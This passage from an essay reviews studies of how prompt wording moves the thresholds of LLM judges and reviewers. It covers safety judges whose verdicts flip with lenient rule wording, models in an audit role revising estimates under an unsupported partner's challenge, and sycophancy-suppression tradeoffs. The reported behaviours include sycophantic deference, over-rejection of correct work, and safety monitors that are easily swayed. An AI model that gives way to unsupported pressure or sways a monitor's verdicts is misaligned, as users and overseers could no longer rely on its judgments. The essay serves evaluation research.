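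The threshold seems to be the easiest thing to change. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models to judge whether an AI had written a text, and varied the prompts to bias their answers. In the 14 comparisons where the answers had room to move, the threshold shifted reliably every time, but sensitivity (d′) did so only three times. The average change in d′ was 0.10, enough to raise a hit rate from 80% to about 83% at the same false-alarm rate.

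Telling base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, what share of texts were AI-written had a weak effect on their answers. The answers shifted only 6% to 51% as far as those of an observer who fully accounted for the stated share. Instruction-trained models may respond more strongly, but a firm shouldn't assume that telling a model the real rate of misstatement will set its threshold correctly.

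*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four models that judge whether AI behavior is safe. Rewording the rules from strict to lenient changed 32% to 70.5% of the models' verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. Even on clear cases, it changed 30% to 68%. A judge should follow the rules it is given, but someone who adds "be skeptical" to a prompt may be choosing a false-alarm rate without knowing what it is.

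Text that contains no instruction can also move the threshold. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that the false-alarm rate fell in all 15 combinations of model and wording when the prompt included an earlier episode of auditing and repairing work, compared with filler of the same length. The researchers detected no gain in discrimination, but after checking the avoided false alarms by hand, they still considered the shift beneficial.

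Some models are too suspicious by default, so instructing them to be more lenient can help. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that models frequently judged correct programs to be faulty. Telling such a model to be more skeptical would probably make its judgments worse.

### Neutral and critical instructions compared

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a model summaries of four invented studies. The first showed a real effect. In the second, an apparent effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for response length. The third had enough data to conclude that there was no effect, and the fourth had too little data to tell.

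In the prompt, the researchers asked for a balanced reading, a completely honest one, an extremely skeptical one, or a determined search for signs of significance. They ran each combination 30 times and used a second model to compare every report with the correct reading. The table shows the share of reports with a wrong conclusion.

| Study summarized | Balanced | Honest | Extremely skeptical | Searching for significance |
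|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Apparent effect explained by response length | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, enough data | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Too little data to tell | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

If the first study counts as sound and the second as flawed, the model had a hit rate of 100% under both the balanced and the skeptical instructions, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0% under the balanced instructions to 97% under the skeptical ones. The skeptical reports cast doubt on the real effect without denying the numbers behind it, for example by citing the sample size or the uniformity of the results.

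An ordinary skeptical prompt would probably do less damage. This one told the model to look only for weaknesses and give the results no benefit of the doubt, which is closer to complete doubt on Glover and Prawitt's continuum than to what auditing standards require. A one-sided report arguably followed the instructions. Skepticism also could not help with the flawed study, because the study's summary already stated that the effect had failed a check. Each row of the table comes from repeated readings of a single summary, so another real effect might have survived more often.

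The "honest" instruction resembles the neutral view. It told the model to separate what the data supported from what was uncertain, and not to exaggerate or minimize anything. It caused no errors on the real effect, but when there was too little data, it did worse than the balanced instruction by only three reports.

Asking a model to explain its verdicts, a milder change than telling it to be skeptical, can also raise false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well OpenAI's older GPT-4o judged whether programs met their requirements. On one set of programming problems, asking for explanations reduced the number of faulty programs GPT-4o accepted from 19 to 0 but increased the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451, or about 14 extra rejections for each additional faulty program caught. On another set, wrong acceptances fell from 4 to 0 and wrong rejections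 rose from 43 to 120.

The prompt did not tell GPT-4o to be harsh. Asking a model for an explanation may encourage it to look for faults, because faults give it more to explain. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes a related hypothesis, that a longer record of the steps behind the recommendation under review invites more doubt. A reviewer affected in this way would reject more correct work without necessarily getting worse at recognizing errors.

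### Wang's experiment on challenged estimates

An auditor also has to decide what to do when someone disputes a conclusion. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested eight models in the role of a senior associate on an audit team. Some models ran with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of twelve settings. The prompt didn't mention skepticism, independence or pressure, so the experiment shows how models behave in an auditor's role without being told to be skeptical.

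The six cases concerned a fictional manufacturer's allowance for bad debts and its reserves for obsolete inventory and warranty claims. Each account appeared in two cases, one where management's figure was far below the audit team's expectation and one where it was slightly below. In one case, management had set aside $850,000 for bad debts, while the team expected $1.9 million to $2 million.

Half of the trials gave the model only management's explanation for the gap. The other half added three supporting documents, including a signed agreement. Wang measured the model's estimate on a scale where 0 was management's figure and 100 was the midpoint of the team's expectation. Each point was worth $11,000 in the bad-debt case.

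With the explanation alone, the average estimate was between 83 and 100 in every setting. With the documents, it fell to 30 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 44 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example. The models mostly held to the team's figure until they had evidence, as auditing standards require.

Each model then received a message that someone considered its estimate too high or too low and that no further information was available, along with a request to reconsider. The challenger was the engagement partner, a fellow senior associate, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). Each combination of setting, challenger and direction had 36 trials. In total, Wang analyzed 9,050 second answers, including those to the control and additional messages.

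Each pair in the table gives the average change after the challenger called the estimate too high, then the average change after the challenger called it too low. Negative numbers indicate revisions toward management's figure.

| Setting | Partner | Peer | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 0 / +8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, low effort | 0 / +14 | 0 / +11 | 0 / +12 | 0 / +3 |
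| GPT-6 Luna, low effort | −7 / +16 | 0 / +7 | 0 / +6 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning | 0 / +23 | 0 / +18 | 0 / +22 | 0 / +10 |
| GPT-6 Sol, high effort | −1 / +19 | 0 / +12 | 0 / +14 | 0 / +4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 / +10 | −4 / +5 | −1 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 / +30 | −1 / 0 | −2 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 / +30 | −14 / +13 | −20 / +17 | −12 / +4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | −52 / +39 | −17 / +29 | −45 / +43 | 0 / +2 |
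| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | −59 / +77 | −18 / +50 | −57 / +59 | +3 / +71 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | −56 / −8 | −42 / −30 | −75 / −4 | −17 / −20 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning | −41 / +33 | −30 / +25 | −49 / +41 | −6 / +9 |

In nine of the twelve settings, the partner's opinion moved the estimate significantly more than a neutral request to confirm or revise it. The peer's opinion did so in seven settings, as did the outside reviewer's. After a correction for multiple testing, the counts fall to eight for the partner, three for the peer and six for the outside reviewer, so the evidence about peers is the weakest. Sonnet, for instance, changed its estimate less often after a peer's challenge than after the neutral request. The Qwen results are hard to interpret because the neutral request alone changed at least 40% of its estimates.

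The CFO had much less influence. When the CFO called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never lowered it, while Haiku lowered it in about a third of trials and Qwen in about a quarter. Gemma with reasoning resisted that challenge but raised its estimate every time the CFO called it too low. This may be more reasonable than it looks, because a CFO who wants a larger allowance is arguing for a lower reported profit.

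Wang included the outside reviewer to test whether the models were deferring to their own firm. If they were, a reviewer from another firm should have had less influence than a colleague, but the outside reviewer's influence was not significantly lower in any setting. Wang concludes that the models distinguish challengers with a stake in the outcome from those without one.

Almost all revisions by the GPT-6 models and Opus were toward the higher, more conservative estimate, and most brought the estimate back to about the audit team's expectation. A model that had accepted a lower figure because of the documents could therefore abandon it when a partner disagreed, even if the partner offered no evidence against them. This looks like skepticism, but the model has given the partner's opinion more weight than the documents. Haiku, Gemma and Qwen with reasoning revised in both directions, as Sonnet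 did when the partner challenged it.

### The career hints

Some messages hinted at a career reward. The partner mentioned that promotions were coming and the model was the front runner, or the CFO mentioned that the company would be hiring and had been impressed with the model's work. Compared with an irrelevant remark of similar length, these hints reduced revisions toward the challenger's view by an average of 5.8 points. The share of trials in which the model newly referred the matter to a manager or partner rose by 41 percentage points, and the share of answers using words such as "threat" or "independence" rose by 59 points.

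The smaller revisions may have had little to do with the inducement. Both hints contained praise, and an earlier version of the partner's irrelevant remark, which said the working papers were in good order, reduced revisions on its own. Compared with that remark, the hints led to significantly smaller revisions in only four settings. The referrals are better evidence that the models recognized a problem. Opus called the CFO's hint a threat in every trial but never called the partner's hint one. Professional ethics rules likewise treat a job with the client as a specific threat to independence.

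According to Wang's summary of earlier research, human auditors yield to superiors who want them to sign off and, within limits, to clients. If so, the models' resistance to the client would be an advantage. But Wang did not test people on these cases, and the human studies used different tasks.

### Why movement does not measure accuracy

Suppose a model puts the bad-debt allowance at $1.95 million, a partner calls this too high, and the model lowers it by 30 points to $1.62 million. The change makes the estimate more accurate if customers eventually fail to pay $1.6 million, but less accurate if they fail to pay $2 million. The company is fictional, so there is no actual outcome to compare with the estimate. The team's expectation can't serve as the right answer either, because it only applies last year's rates to this year's figures. A model that never changes its estimate may therefore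 be showing good judgment or failing to adjust when it should.

Wang instead compares the models with a rule drawn from auditing standards, that an estimate should change only when there is a new reason. Breaking this rule matters even if the new figure is better. The revised answers usually derived the figure again from the case materials, and only a minority mentioned the challenger. Someone who read only the final answer would see two reviewers agreeing and would not know that the model had found reasons for an opinion the challenger supplied.

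The cases also can't separate distrust of management from a preference for large allowances, since management's figure was always below the team's. Companies sometimes set aside too much in a good year so they can release the excess as profit in a bad one. A skeptical auditor would then argue for a smaller allowance. To measure discrimination, a researcher would need allowances that were too high, too low and about right, and challengers who were sometimes correct.

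### The cost of suppressing agreement

Wang suggests telling the model to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence, but has not tested this. A model told to resist unsupported opinions may also resist good evidence.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found this problem in models trained to avoid sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. They trained four small models to keep a correct answer when a user disputed it without evidence, then tested how often the models corrected a wrong answer when given a passage that supported the right one.

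After being trained to resist pressure, one model from Meta's Llama family abandoned correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often on a fact-checking task, but it also corrected wrong answers 53.7 points less often. The same model improved on both measures on questions about little-known subjects, so the tradeoff isn't inevitable. Among the three models that learned to resist pressure, the tradeoff appeared in three of four sets of questions. Training models both to keep correct answers and to correct wrong ones reduced the tradeoff but didn't eliminate it.

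Instructing a language model to defer less to users can also make it defer less to other sources. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models prompts that discouraged deference to the user. The prompts mentioned only the user, but models also became less willing to accept an answer from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Across four advanced models, the two reductions were correlated at 0.87. The prompts seem to have made models require more support before accepting an answer from anyone.

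The differences between models show why resistance to the user is a poor measure of judgment.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a trustworthy source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

If adopting the trustworthy source's answer counts as a hit and adopting the user's unsupported answer counts as a false alarm, d′ is about 1.3 for Sonnet 5 and 0.2 for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 responded more to the difference in support, although it was far too ready to agree, and Opus 5 looks like the better skeptic if one considers only responses to the user. These d′ values don't measure accuracy, because the trustworthy sources sometimes endorsed wrong answers. They suggest testing any skeptical instruction with corrections that deserve acceptance as well as with pressure that doesn't.

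### Models as participants and the use of questionnaires

Isack's 2024 working paper, *Replicating reason*, used GPT-4 in place of human participants in audit judgment experiments. According to Wang's summary, GPT-4 behaved like human auditors in some contexts but not in others, and was not put under pressure. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) used the same approach on a much larger scale, giving three models the materials from 156 psychology and management experiments and collecting as many responses as the original studies had.

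A hundred auditors differ in experience and temperament, whereas a hundred GPT-4 answers to the same prompt differ only because of randomness in how the model generates text. Those answers can show precisely how GPT-4 responds to a case, but they provide little evidence of how much auditors disagree.

Assigning a language model a professional role doesn't necessarily give it professional judgment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) ran GPT-4o through an experiment that professional judges and students had already taken. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, as with the students, whereas the judges showed the opposite pattern. The researchers tried to make it decide more like a judge but failed, including with a prompt that asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). Telling a model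 that it is an audit partner with 20 years' experience may change its vocabulary more than how it evaluates an allowance.

The same doubt applies to giving a model the Hurtt scale of trait skepticism. A model could easily score high, especially if told to be skeptical, and the score might then reflect only that instruction. The model may also have learned from published research how skeptical people answer. As with people, consistent answers would not show that the scale measures skepticism.

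Questionnaire scores would be meaningful if they predicted how models review work. To test this, researchers could give the questionnaire to many models under the same neutral prompt and compare their scores with their hit rates and false-alarm rates on files with known errors. With only 12 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, far above the average correlation of about 0.1 in studies of people.

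Some models seem to have stable dispositions. In Wang's experiment, almost all of GPT-6 Sol's revisions were upward, whether it used no reasoning, a little or a lot. Wang learned this from the model's decisions, without asking it to describe itself. Firms use questionnaires partly because they can't watch every applicant conduct an audit, but they can have a model review a thousand test files before they use it and count its errors.
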